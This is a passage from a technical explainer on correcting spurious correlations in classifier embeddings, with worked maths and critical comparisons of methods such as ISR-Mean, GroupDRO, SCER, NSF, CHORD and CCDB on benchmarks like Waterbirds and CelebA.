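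DREAM makes two corrections to the embeddings. The first subtracts the mean of the real images from real embeddings and the mean of the synthetic images from synthetic ones, with both means computed on the newest classes. The second finds, for each new class, the direction in which the real images differ most from the centre of the synthetic images. It combines these directions into five shared ones and shrinks every embedding by 80% along them.

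| Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3% |
| Subtract the domain means | 41.0% |
| Shrink the shared directions | 58.5% |
| Both | 67.7% |
| Both, plus a loss that pulls embeddings toward real class means | 69.7% |

Training on real images of all classes together gives 70.5%, so the full method removes nearly all of the damage. Subtracting the domain means recovered only 7.8 of the 36.5 points gained by the full method, although it would remove the whole shift from fixed embeddings if the effects of class and domain were additive. The real–synthetic difference may vary between classes, as Yue and colleagues found for image styles. The network could also recreate the difference as it continues to learn. The second correction handles variation between classes better because it reduces domain effects of any size along the shared directions.

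Reducing those directions by 80% gave 69.7% accuracy, but removing them completely lowered it to 56.9%. They must therefore also contain useful information about the classes, unlike in the running model, where the core and spurious directions are at right angles.

The paper also varied the domain by generating half of the classes with one image generator and half with another. Without any correction, average accuracy rose from 33.0% with a single generator to 39.2% with two. The account predicts an increase, because a less uniform synthetic style is a less reliable sign of an old class.

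## How can the means be corrected when domains are labelled?

If every training image has a domain label, simple arithmetic can remove the spurious part of the difference between class means. Options include balancing the class means across domains, sampling groups equally, and regressing on class and domain together. In the additive model, all three recover $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ with enough data.

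### Balancing, equal sampling and joint regression

For waterbirds in the running model, the balanced class mean is

$$\tfrac12(m_c+m_s)+\tfrac12(m_c-m_s) = m_c ,$$

and for landbirds it is $-m_c$, so the difference is $2m_c = \Delta_{\text{core}}$. Balancing also corrects the midpoint, which matters in datasets like CelebA, where the two class means shift by different amounts.

Equal sampling changes the training set instead. We could keep only 56 images from each Waterbirds group, leaving 224 of the 4,795. Class and domain are then uncorrelated, so $\rho = 0$ in the shift formula and the ordinary class means differ by $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. Alternatively, we could keep every image and weight its loss in inverse proportion to the size of its group. A waterbird on land would then have a weight of 21.4, and a landbird on land 0.34.

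Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, prove that discarding and reweighting lead to the same classifier with unlimited data, because the weights cancel the group shares. With limited data they differ, and the class difference computed from 224 images has almost three times the variance of the difference between balanced means, which use every image. Discarding can still work better, as described above, for a network large enough to memorise its minority images.

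Joint regression predicts each feature from class and domain together. Let $b_c$ be the coefficients on $y$ and $b_s$ the coefficients on $a$. Least squares requires

$$\mathbb{E}[yx] = b_c + \rho\, b_s, \qquad \mathbb{E}[ax] = \rho\, b_c + b_s ,$$

which gives

$$b_c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[yx]-\rho\,\mathbb{E}[ax]}{1-\rho^2}.$$

In the worked example, $\mathbb{E}[yx] = (1, 1.8)$ and $\mathbb{E}[ax] = (0.9, 2)$. Subtracting 0.9 times the second vector from the first gives $(0.19, 0)$, and dividing by 0.19 gives $(1,0) = m_c$. The class difference, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$, is twice this vector. The regression's intercept gives the midpoint.

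With any of these three corrections, the nearest-class-mean classifier is 84.1% accurate in every group of the worked example. The corrections can give different results if class and domain interact, and all three are noisier than the raw means when the minority groups are small. Regression has the advantage of working even when one group is missing, as long as the effects are additive.

### Subtracting each domain's mean

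Subtracting the mean of all water images from each water image, and the mean of all land images from each land image, removes the background but also part of the bird.

The average class in domain $a$ is $\rho a$, because most birds over water are waterbirds. The domain mean is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid a] = a\,(m_s + \rho\, m_c),$$

which is $(0.9, 2)$ over water. Subtracting it leaves

$$\tilde x = (y-\rho a)\,m_c + \varepsilon .$$

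The average of $a$ in class $y$ is $\rho y$, so the class means are now $\pm(1-\rho^2)\,m_c$ and their difference is

$$\tilde\mu_+-\tilde\mu_- = (1-\rho^2)\,\Delta_{\text{core}} .$$

This looks like a success because the difference points exactly along the core direction. In the worked example it is $(0.38, 0)$. But the groups within each class have moved apart along that direction:

| Group | First coordinate before | First coordinate after | Accuracy with threshold at zero |
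|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds over water | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| Waterbirds over land | 1 | 1.9 | 97% |
| Landbirds over land | −1 | −0.1 | 54% |
| Landbirds over water | −1 | −1.9 | 97% |

The majority groups are now only 0.1 from the threshold, so the classifier does little better than guessing on them. Its average accuracy on the training mix is 56%, compared with 84% for balanced means and 94% for raw means.

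In the original features, a bird over water now needs a first coordinate above 0.9 to be classified as a waterbird, while a bird over land needs one above −0.9. The base rates imply that the threshold should instead be lower over water, since 95% of birds there are waterbirds. The most accurate rule that uses the background would set it at −1.47.

The direction itself gives 84.1% accuracy in every group when it is applied to features with no domain mean subtracted. The errors come from subtracting a domain mean that also contains class signal. When class and domain are perfectly correlated, this subtraction removes the whole class difference.

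Joint regression avoids this because it estimates the effect of the domain while holding the class fixed. Its coefficient on $a$ is $(0,2)$, not $(0.9,2)$, and subtracting $a\,(0,2)$ leaves $y\,m_c+\varepsilon$. Averaging the waterbird and landbird means over water with equal weight also gives $(0,2)$.

Carrying out the regression in two steps also shows how it differs from the shortcut. The first step subtracts each domain's average from both the features and the class labels, so the labels become $y-\rho a$ and the features become $(y-\rho a)\,m_c+\varepsilon$. The second step regresses these features on these labels, which gives $m_c$ exactly. The shortcut adjusts the features but not the labels.

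DREAM, described above, also avoids the problem, because it computes both of its domain means on the same classes.

### When some domain labels are wrong

Balancing is very sensitive to mistakes in the domain labels. Suppose a class has 95 images over water and 5 over land, and 5% of the domain labels are wrong in each background. On average, the group labelled "land" then contains 4.75 water images and 4.75 land images, so the background signal cancels out in its mean. Averaging this mean with the nearly correct water mean gives about $(1, 1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

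Stromberg and colleagues derive the minority share that remains after balancing with wrong labels. Let $\pi = (1-p)/2$ be the true share of each minority group in the whole dataset and $q$ the proportion of wrong domain labels. The apparent share is $\pi_q = (1-q)\pi + q(\tfrac12-\pi)$, and the true share after balancing is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\pi}{4\pi_q} + \frac{q\,\pi}{4(\tfrac12-\pi_q)} .$$

For the worked example, this formula gives the following results:

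| Wrong domain labels | True minority share of each class after balancing | Minority accuracy, nearest class mean | Minority accuracy, LDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 25% | 24% | 69% |
| 10% | 16% | 16% | 56% |
| 20% | 9% | 12% | 38% |
| 50% | 5% | 10.3% | 23.2% |

With only 5% of the labels wrong, the nearest-class-mean classifier loses most of the benefit of balancing, while LDA keeps more of it. Joint regression on the wrong labels gives the same shifted class difference as balancing, so it doesn't protect against label errors.

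Stromberg and colleagues prove that, for classifiers trained with squared loss, worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as the error rate in the domain labels rises, and that at a 50% error rate it equals that of ordinary training. They assume that mistakes are equally likely in every group. They also cite evidence that as many as 40% of human class labels can be wrong, and suggest that domain labels may have similar error rates.

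### ISR-Mean

Balancing estimates how much of the domain is in each class mean. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, instead look for the directions in which the domains differ and remove them from the features. Their method, ISR-Mean, has four steps:

1. Choose one class and compute its mean in each domain.
2. Subtract the average of these means and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary.
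3. Keep only the directions in which they don't vary.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on what remains, using all the training data.

In the worked example, the waterbird means are $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. They differ only in the second coordinate, so ISR-Mean removes it. The classifier then uses only the first coordinate and reaches 84.1% accuracy in every group. It doesn't require the domain label of a test image.

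Because ISR-Mean uses the means of only one class, it can work when a group of the other class is missing. It is also less sensitive to wrong domain labels than balancing. With 5% wrong labels, the two waterbird means become about $(1,2)$ and $(1,0)$, which are closer together than before but still differ only in the second coordinate. With unlimited data, ISR-Mean therefore finds the right direction at any error rate below 50%.

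Wang and colleagues prove that the method recovers the core features if there are more domains than spurious dimensions. Their model differs slightly from the running one, since the spurious features in each domain are centred on $y\mu_e$, where the vector $\mu_e$ depends on the domain. With $E$ domains, subtracting the average leaves at most $E-1$ independent differences. To find all $d_s$ spurious dimensions, we therefore need

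$$E \ge d_s + 1 .$$

The domains must also differ enough for their means to reveal every spurious dimension. The theorem assumes unlimited data in each domain and features that are a fixed, invertible linear mixture of core and spurious parts.

With too few domains, some spurious directions look like core directions. Suppose one camera took all the waterbird photographs and another took all the landbird photographs, each over both land and water. The camera then shifts the waterbird mean over land and the waterbird mean over water in the same way, so ISR-Mean keeps that direction and the classifier can use it.

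ISR-Mean can also remove too much. If the core and spurious directions aren't at right angles, removing the spurious direction also removes part of the core difference. With $m_c$ at 45 degrees to $m_s$ and the same noise, accuracy would fall from 84% to 76%. When class and domain interact, the result also depends on which class's means we use. The floating-bird feature varies between backgrounds for waterbirds but not for landbirds, so ISR-Mean would discard it if we used the waterbird means and keep it if we used the landbird means.

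Another weakness is sampling noise. In the invented case with 2,048 dimensions and a background difference of length 4, the difference between the two waterbird means would contain noise of length 6.2, mostly from the 56 images over land. Removing the direction estimated from these means would leave 84% of the length of the true background difference. Estimating the direction from the landbird means, which include 184 images over water, would leave 65%.

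Wang and colleagues first tested ISR-Mean on synthetic data with five core and five spurious dimensions. On the task closest to their theory, it matched a classifier that used only the core features once there were more than five domains, as the theorem predicts. They then applied it to the embeddings of trained networks, replacing the final layer and treating each background, gender or use of negation as a domain. The table shows worst-group accuracy. "Reweighted" means that the network was trained with more weight on small groups.

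| Dataset | Network's training | Original final layer | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds | Reweighted | 87.7% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA | Reweighted | 84.4% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| MultiNLI | Reweighted | 64.7% | 67.9% | 66.3% |

The variant ISR-Cov compares the covariance of one class in two domains and removes the directions in which the variance differs. It needs only two domains, but the spurious features must vary more in one than in the other. In the running model it would find no directions to remove, because every group has the same covariance. It still did better than ISR-Mean on all three networks with ordinary training, so real domains must differ in more than their means. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.1%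 to 90.1% alongside this gain.

ISR-Mean also raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings of Waterbirds from 53.0% to 71.8%. With the ordinarily trained network, it still reached 73.4% when only 10% of the training images had domain labels. Only about six waterbirds over land and 18 landbirds over water were then labelled, so real embeddings are probably much less noisy along the relevant directions than the invented case. A follow-up, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), extends ISR-Mean to more than two classes and to regression.

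### GroupDRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) uses the domain labels during training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced it in the same paper as Waterbirds. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_f \max_q \sum_g q_g\, L_g(f),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

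In practice, GroupDRO changes the weights gradually. After each training step, it multiplies each group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With $\eta = 0.01$, if one group's loss is higher than another's by 1 for 100 steps, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7. Unlike fixed reweighting, GroupDRO can give a small group little weight if it is easy.

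In the running model, GroupDRO also finds the core direction. Reversing the sign of a linear classifier's background weight swaps the losses of the majority and minority groups, so the worst-group loss stays the same. The average of the original and reversed classifiers puts no weight on the background, and because the logistic loss is convex, its worst-group loss is no higher than that of the other two.

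A large network can escape this logic by memorising the minority images, so GroupDRO depends heavily on regularisation and on stopping the training early.

Well-tuned GroupDRO may leave little to correct in the final layer. When Wang and colleagues applied ISR-Mean to GroupDRO networks, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.8% to 90.4% on Waterbirds, but rose from 88.2% to 91.0% on CelebA and from 78.4% to 79.0% on MultiNLI.

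### SCER's penalties on the group means

Park and colleagues add two penalties to the GroupDRO loss, based on their formula for worst-group error. They call the method SCER. At each training step it does the following:

1. Compute the embeddings, the loss of each group and the GroupDRO loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}$.
2. Average the embeddings in each group.
3. Compute the spurious difference from pairs of domains within a class, and the core difference from pairs of classes within a domain.
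4. Measure how strongly the final layer's weights align with each difference.
5. Update the whole network to lower the total loss.

If $\beta_j$ is the weight vector for class $j$ and there are $m$ classes, the spurious penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}} = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \frac{\beta_j^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\lVert\beta_j\rVert_\Sigma},$$

and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$ is the same with $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. The total loss is

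$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{\text{core}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}} .$$

Training can lower this loss by changing the final weights or the embedding, for example by moving waterbirds over land closer to waterbirds over water. In one timing test, each training step took 0.099 seconds, compared with 0.092 for GroupDRO and 0.065 for ordinary training.

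The penalties don't match the theorem exactly, because the theorem uses signed differences between group means, while the method takes the absolute value of every coordinate. Suppose the true core difference is $(1,-1)$, which the method replaces with $(1,1)$. With equal noise in both coordinates, the ideal weight vector is $(1,-1)$. This is orthogonal to $(1,1)$, so the core term doesn't reward it. Likewise, the spurious term wouldn't penalize a classifier that relies entirely on a spurious difference of $(1,-1)$.

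Averaging over classes causes another problem. With two classes, predictions depend only on the difference between the two weight vectors and on the intercepts. If the vectors are exact opposites, their alignments cancel in the average and both penalties are zero, no matter how much the classifier relies on the background. The method also computes $\Sigma$ from all embeddings together, whereas the theorem uses the covariance within a group. The theorem therefore only motivates the penalties, and the evidence for SCER has to come from experiments.

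Its worst-group accuracy was 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 76.8% on MultiNLI. Park and colleagues also varied the correlation on a version of ColorMNIST with two classes and two colours. 25% of its class labels are wrong, so a classifier that recognised every digit and ignored colour would score about 75%. The percentages at the top of the table are majority shares.

| Worst-group accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | One group missing |
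|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9% | 7.8% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| LISA | 73.2% | 72.9% | 71.4% | 10.2% | 13.5% |
| GroupDRO | 73.1% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| SCER | 73.6% | 73.0% | 72.8% | 56.0% | 59.6% |

At 80% and 90%, three of the methods are so close to the 75% limit that we can learn little from the comparison. The gap between SCER and GroupDRO grows to 17 points at 99%, where the smallest group has only 138 images.

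It is almost as large with one group missing. GroupDRO can't give weight to a group with no images, but SCER can still extrapolate from the other three groups if the effects are additive. The other minority group has 3,000 images, so the experiment isn't simply a more extreme version of the 99% case. Park and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which are balanced in ColorMNIST, so the missing group probably influenced the choice of model, though this applies to all the methods.

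Park and colleagues measured the effect of the penalties separately from that of GroupDRO in an experiment at 95%. Worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with GroupDRO alone, 71.6% with either penalty added and 72.8% with both. The gain of about two points exceeds the variation of 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs. When they replaced the covariance-weighted length $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\Sigma$ with ordinary length, accuracy fell to 70.0%, slightly below GroupDRO alone. On CelebA, accuracy was 89.0% with GroupDRO alone, about 91% with either penalty added and 91.4% with the best combination.

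### How strong is the baseline?

On Waterbirds, SCER's advantage depends mostly on which GroupDRO result we use for comparison. Its main table lists GroupDRO at 78.6%, a figure from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. *Let Samples Speak*, by Li and colleagues, lists GroupDRO at 91.4%, slightly above SCER's 91.2%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, report a value in between:

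| Source of the Waterbirds result | Ordinary training | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, main comparison | 69.1% | 78.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | 64.9% | 87.2% |
| Park and colleagues, early-stopping comparison | not listed | 90.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | 62.9% | 90.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 72.6% | 91.4% |

The GroupDRO results differ by almost 13 points, about as much as SCER's apparent gain in the main table. The training set-ups differ in several ways, so we can't tell from these numbers alone what causes the gap. Early stopping is a plausible contributor, since Park and colleagues describe it as essential for GroupDRO.

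Their appendix contains a fairer comparison, in which SCER follows the set-up of an earlier paper that used GroupDRO with early stopping:

| Worst-group accuracy | GroupDRO with early stopping | SCER |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| CelebA | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| MultiNLI | 73.5% | 77.9% |
| CivilComments, four groups | 80.4% | 82.9% |

SCER still does better on all four datasets, but its lead on Waterbirds shrinks from 12.6 points to 1. The GroupDRO figures come from the earlier paper, so tuning could explain part of the remaining difference. The appendix also lists 91.0% on Waterbirds for Kirichenko and colleagues' method, which retrains only the final layer. The main table omits this method because it uses group labels at a different stage.

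Small gains in worst-group accuracy near 91% are hard to interpret on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues trained and tested an ordinary network on the images with the backgrounds removed, and its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%. They suggest that methods with higher scores on the full images may have overfitted the benchmark. But 85.6% isn't a firm upper limit, because landbirds still outnumber waterbirds in those training images, and group methods also correct the class balance. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained and tested on grey backgrounds scored about ten points higher.

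Removing the two minority groups from Waterbirds gives a clearer test of what domain labels can do, because the domain label then contains the same information as the class label. As a result, it is impossible to compute a balanced class mean, joint regression has no unique solution, and ISR-Mean has only one mean per class. GroupDRO can only balance the two classes. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on this version of the dataset, worst-group accuracy was 46.4% for ordinary training, 48.2% for retraining the final layer, 56.4% for reweighting and 56.5% for GroupDRO.

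## How can the means be corrected when domain labels are missing?

Without domain labels, we can't compute the group means or even count the groups, so a correction needs another way to identify which samples belong to the minority groups. A large shift can provide one, because it leaves minority samples closer to the wrong class mean than to their own.

### How a large shift exposes the minority groups

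In *Let Samples Speak*, Li and colleagues base a method called NSF (Neutralizing Spurious Features) on this effect. For each sample they compute the *relative distance*

$$d(x) = \lVert x-\mu_y\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_{q}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mu_y$ is the mean of the sample's own class and $\mu_q$ is the closest mean of any other class. A positive value means that the sample lies closer to the wrong class.

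In the running model the class means are $\pm w$ with $w = m_c+\rho\,m_s$, so $d(x) = -4\,y\,w\cdot x$. Without noise, this is $-4(C+\rho S)$ for every majority sample and $-4(C-\rho S)$ for every minority sample. The majority value is always negative. The minority value is positive if and only if

$$\rho S > C,$$

which is also the condition for the raw class means to misclassify most minority samples.

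Theorem 1 of NSF is the same result in different notation. Its data model has a core feature $y$, a spurious feature $Ba$ and noise in the remaining coordinates, so $C=1$ and $S=B^2$. The theorem requires $1-(2p-1)^2B^4<0$, which is $\rho^2S^2>C^2$. Under this condition, two samples of the same class have relative distances of opposite sign if and only if they come from different domains. The theorem holds for every sample because the noise affects only coordinates in which both class means are zero, so it cancels from $d$.

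In the worked example, $\rho S = 3.6$ and $C = 1$. A waterbird over land at $(1,-2)$ has squared distance 14.44 from the waterbird mean $(1,1.8)$ and 4.04 from the landbird mean $(-1,-1.8)$, so the difference is $d = 10.4$. For a waterbird over water, $d = -18.4$. Splitting the waterbirds by the sign of $d$ therefore separates the two backgrounds exactly, without domain labels.

Theorem 2 uses this split to correct the mean. It averages the two subset means with equal weight, which gives

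$$\tfrac12(1,2)+\tfrac12(1,-2) = (1,0).$$

This is the balanced class mean. SPROD splits each class in the same way but keeps the subset means separate.

Noise in the core and spurious coordinates makes the split imperfect. With $\sigma = 1$, the waterbird subsets have the same means as in the SPROD example, $(1.02, 2.02)$ and $(0.66,-1.77)$, which average to $(0.84, 0.12)$. The background part has almost disappeared, and a nearest-class-mean classifier with these means has 76% minority accuracy instead of 10%. At weaker correlations the result is different:

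| $p$ | $\rho S/C$ | Raw means: majority | Raw means: minority | Averaged subset means: majority | Averaged subset means: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.6 | 98.7% | 10.3% | 90% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 98.3% | 24.0% | 73% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | 95.3% | 57.4% | 37% | 98% |

At $p = 0.60$, the shift still lowers the minority groups' accuracy by 27 points compared with true balanced means, but it is too small to meet the theorem's condition. Without noise, no waterbirds would lie closer to the landbird mean than to their own, and NSF would not split the class. With noise, a fifth of the waterbirds do lie closer to the landbird mean, mostly birds over land that also look like landbirds. Many ordinary waterbirds over land stay in the other subset, so giving the subsets equal weight overcorrects, and the classifier associates water with landbirds. Its worst-group accuracy is 37%,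 lower than with no correction. These figures apply only to NSF's estimate of the means, because NSF then trains a new classifier.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker biases may limit the method. They argue that networks tend to rely on strong features, so a model becomes biased only when the spurious feature is the stronger one. But in the running model, any positive correlation tilts the class means toward the background, whether or not $S$ exceeds $C$.

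### From corrected means to a classifier

After splitting each class and averaging its subset means, NSF takes two more steps, both on fixed embeddings:

1. Learn one transformation for all classes, $t(x) = v\odot(x-b)+b$, which scales each coordinate (or *channel*) by its own factor in $v$ around a centre in $b$. Training moves every sample toward the corrected mean of its class and penalises large factors.
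2. Train a new final layer on the transformed embeddings. Half of each batch comes from samples that were closer to their own class mean from the start. The other half comes from samples that were closer to the wrong mean but return to their own class after the transformation.

In the noiseless example, the best transformation keeps the bird coordinate and multiplies the background coordinate by zero. This works because the bird and background occupy separate channels. If every channel contains the same mix of the two, scaling the channels can't remove one without the other.

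Requiring samples to return to their own class also gives some protection against wrong labels. Suppose that 95 waterbirds are over water, five are over land, and five landbirds over land are mislabelled as waterbirds. Without noise, all ten birds over land are closer to the landbird mean. The mean of this subset is $(0,-2)$, and averaging it with $(1,2)$, the mean of the waterbirds over water, gives $(0.5,0)$. The background still cancels, but the bird signal is halved. Once the transformation removes the background, the five real waterbirds return to their class and the five mislabelled landbirds don't, so the new final layer never trains on those landbirds.

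On Waterbirds, each step by itself raised worst-group accuracy, from 72.6% with ordinary training to 87.9% with only the transformation and 86.9% with only the new sampling. Using both raised it to 91.4%. It also rose from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA, from 68.1% to 73.1% on MultiNLI and from 57.1% to 79.5% on CivilComments. The corrections took seconds once the embeddings were available.

### A direct test of the corrected mean

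Li and colleagues tested whether the corrected mean matters by replacing the two subsets with random samples of each class, whose average is the ordinary class mean. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.1% with the original subsets, 74.0% with the random ones, and 72.6% with ordinary training. They conclude that moving samples toward a biased mean damages the embedding.

The choice of data complicates this conclusion, because they learned the transformation on embeddings of the validation images, not the training images. *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification* (Zhao, Li and Zhang, 2025) reports that the Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on each background and 133 waterbirds on each. Class and background are uncorrelated in that set, so the ordinary class mean is already a balanced mean. The random subsets should therefore have given nearly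 the same target as perfect domain labels would.

The real subsets probably gave a target that leans toward the minority. For example, if 33 of the 133 waterbirds on land, and no other waterbirds, lie closer to the landbird mean, averaging the two subset means gives the images on land about 71% of the weight. So the experiment shows that the split contains useful information about hard minority images, but not that a balanced mean works better than a shifted one.

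Minority images can stand out even when $\rho = 0$. A network that has learned to use the background may represent water and waterbirds along partly the same direction. A waterbird over land can then lie closer to the landbird mean even if both class means are balanced. This wouldn't happen in the running model, because it keeps the core and spurious directions at right angles.

CelebA is a cleaner case because its validation set keeps the correlation. By Zhao and colleagues' counts, 94% of the blond people in that set are women, compared with 51% of the others. The gain from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA therefore can't come from balanced validation data.

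On CheXpert, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, again using validation embeddings, but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. GroupDRO, which used group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.5%. CheXpert is mainly a case of imbalance, so some of NSF's gain may come from predicting a rarer class more often. Li and colleagues' heat maps of X-rays concentrated on medical devices for the ordinary model and on clinically relevant areas for the corrected one. The heat maps support their interpretation but don't measure how much of the 39-point gain came from ignoring the devices.

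### CHORD

Distance from a class mean is an ambiguous signal. A waterbird can lie near the landbird mean because of its background, but also because it is small, partly hidden or mislabelled. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, make this criticism of NSF, which several of them had helped to develop. Their new method, CHORD, looks for splits in several feature spaces, which they call *views*, and tests each split in the embedding of the model they want to correct:

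1. In each view, compute the class means and split every class by relative distance, as in NSF.
2. Transfer only the list of which images fall into which subset. Average the subset means in the target model's embedding and learn a per-channel transformation there.
3. Keep the images that lie closer to the wrong class mean both in the view and in the target embedding, and that return to their own class after the transformation.
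4. Combine these images across views, with more weight on those that several views support.
5. Train a new final layer on batches drawn half from these weighted images and half from the majority.

For images, the views come from six pretrained networks, including CLIP, and from the target model. A bird that is hard to recognise in one network's embedding may be easy to recognise in another's, whereas the background may stand out in both. The other networks do not need to use the same coordinates as the target, because only lists of images pass between them. Later predictions do not use the other networks.

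A further view rescales the target embedding by its within-class covariance. Finding the nearest class mean in this space is LDA, apart from a small stabilising term. Rescaling can reveal a domain hidden by large but irrelevant variation, but it hides the domain if the domain causes much of the within-class variation. In the running model at $p=0.75$, 76% of the minority samples are closer to the wrong mean in the original space, and only 31% are after rescaling. CHORD includes this view only when it passes a test based on how many images it corrects, which the researchers describe as a heuristic.

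They tested CHORD on seven benchmarks. The task in the two new ones, CREMA-D and MEAD, is to recognise emotion in recorded speech. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which for the speech datasets is averaged over several ways of grouping the speakers or recordings.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | NSF | CHORD | GroupDRO (uses group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
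| CelebA | 47.2% | 84.3% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 73.1% | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| CheXpert | 31.2% | 70.2% | 71.4% | 74.5% |
| CREMA-D | 59.6% | 60.6% | 67.0% | 59.2% |
| MEAD | 48.4% | 50.8% | 52.8% | 47.3% |

CHORD outperforms NSF on all seven datasets, but by less than three points on five of them. On the first four datasets, it beats the best competing method that doesn't use bias labels by only 0.3 to 0.9 points. The comparison with GroupDRO on speech is weak because the researchers didn't tune GroupDRO there and trained each of its models only once.

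The CREMA-D results show an advantage of not naming the domain in advance. A single CHORD model did better than ordinary training under all five groupings the researchers tested, which were based on sex, race and age. The largest gain was for age quartiles, from 52.6% to 64.5%. When the researchers swapped the roles of hair colour and gender in CelebA without changing CHORD's settings, worst-group accuracy for predicting gender rose from 87.2% to 96.0%. A method that always removed hair colour or always removed gender would have failed on one of the two CelebA tasks.

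In ablations on CelebA, using only the target view gave 84.3%. Adding the other views with equal weight on all the selected images raised this to 86.8%, and weighting the images by their support raised it to 89.1%. Removing any one of the six networks still gave at least 86.9%, so no single network was essential.

When the researchers replaced all six networks' splits with random splits of the same size, accuracy fell to 75.3%, well below the result for the target view alone. So the splits from other networks contain real information, and bad splits can lower accuracy. In another experiment, with one random split, accuracy was 77.1% without the requirement that images return to their own class and 83.4% with it. The requirement made little difference when the split came from CLIP, so it mainly limits the damage from bad splits.

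Another variant tests the balanced means by using the original class means in the return test instead. Its accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 82.4% for the target view alone in the same experiment. Because CelebA's validation data are still biased, this is better evidence for balancing than the random-subset test on Waterbirds, though the difference is much smaller.

CHORD does not solve the problem of a weak shift, because it selects only images that already lie closer to the wrong mean in the target embedding. The extra views can help separate minority images from merely difficult ones, but they can't add a minority image that the target embedding places near its own class mean. Li and colleagues list this restriction among the method's limitations, along with the need for an embedding that still contains the core features.

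### Matching the distributions of the classes

Zhao and colleagues' method, class-conditional distribution balancing (CCDB), looks for sample weights that give the classes similar distributions in a feature space dominated by the spurious features, without searching for minority samples. If the background features have the same distribution in every class, they carry no information about the class.

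For each class $k$, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Let $\mu_k(u)$ and $C_k(u)$ be the mean and covariance of the class under weights $u$, and let $\bar\mu$ and $\bar C$ be those of the whole training set. CCDB minimises

$$\frac1K\sum_k\Big(\lVert\mu_k(u)-\bar\mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{dist}(C_k(u),\bar C)\Big),$$

where $\operatorname{dist}$ measures the difference between two covariance matrices. Each summand is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

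If the features contain only the background coordinate of the running model, the overall mean is zero. A weighted class mean is zero only when both backgrounds have equal weight, so CCDB recovers the balanced weights without domain labels. These weights make the difference of shares in the general shift formula zero.

If the features also describe the bird, matching the class means is harmful, because moving the waterbirds' weighted mean toward the landbirds gives the most weight to waterbirds that look like landbirds. CCDB therefore assumes that the features are almost purely spurious. To approximate this, Zhao and colleagues deliberately train a biased network on a random part of the training set, usually half, with a penalty that pulls samples of the same class together. They then use its embeddings to find the weights and train the final classifier on samples drawn according to those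 weights.

They also cap the weights, so the balance is only partial. Full balance on Waterbirds would require both classes to match the overall share of 74% land, so a waterbird on land would need about 54 times the weight of one on water. Their cap allows a ratio of at most 20. They report that minority groups received roughly ten times the weight of majority groups. At a ratio of exactly ten, water backgrounds would have 65% of the weight among waterbirds and 34% among landbirds. The difference between these shares would fall from 0.90 to 0.31, which removes about two thirds of the shift.

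Worst-group accuracy was 90.5% on Waterbirds, 85.3% on CelebA and 75.0% on CivilComments. On coloured digits, with ten classes and only 0.5% of the training images going against the correlation, CCDB reached 83.2% on an unbiased test set, compared with 35.2% for ordinary training and 63.1% for GroupDRO. The validation images were as biased as the training images, so the improvement can't have come from balanced validation data.

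### Separate outputs for easy and hard samples

Garg and colleagues build the inferred groups into the classifier with *neural classification trees*. They train a network for only one to three epochs, then divide each class into an "easy" part that the network classifies correctly and a "hard" part that it misclassifies. In the next round, the network has a separate output for each part, so a two-class problem has four outputs. The output with the highest score determines both the predicted class and the inferred group. Further rounds can split the parts again.

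In place of domain labels, this method assumes *simplicity bias*, a tendency of networks to learn simple features first. If the early network predicts the domain instead of the class except in a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, the share of minority samples among its errors is

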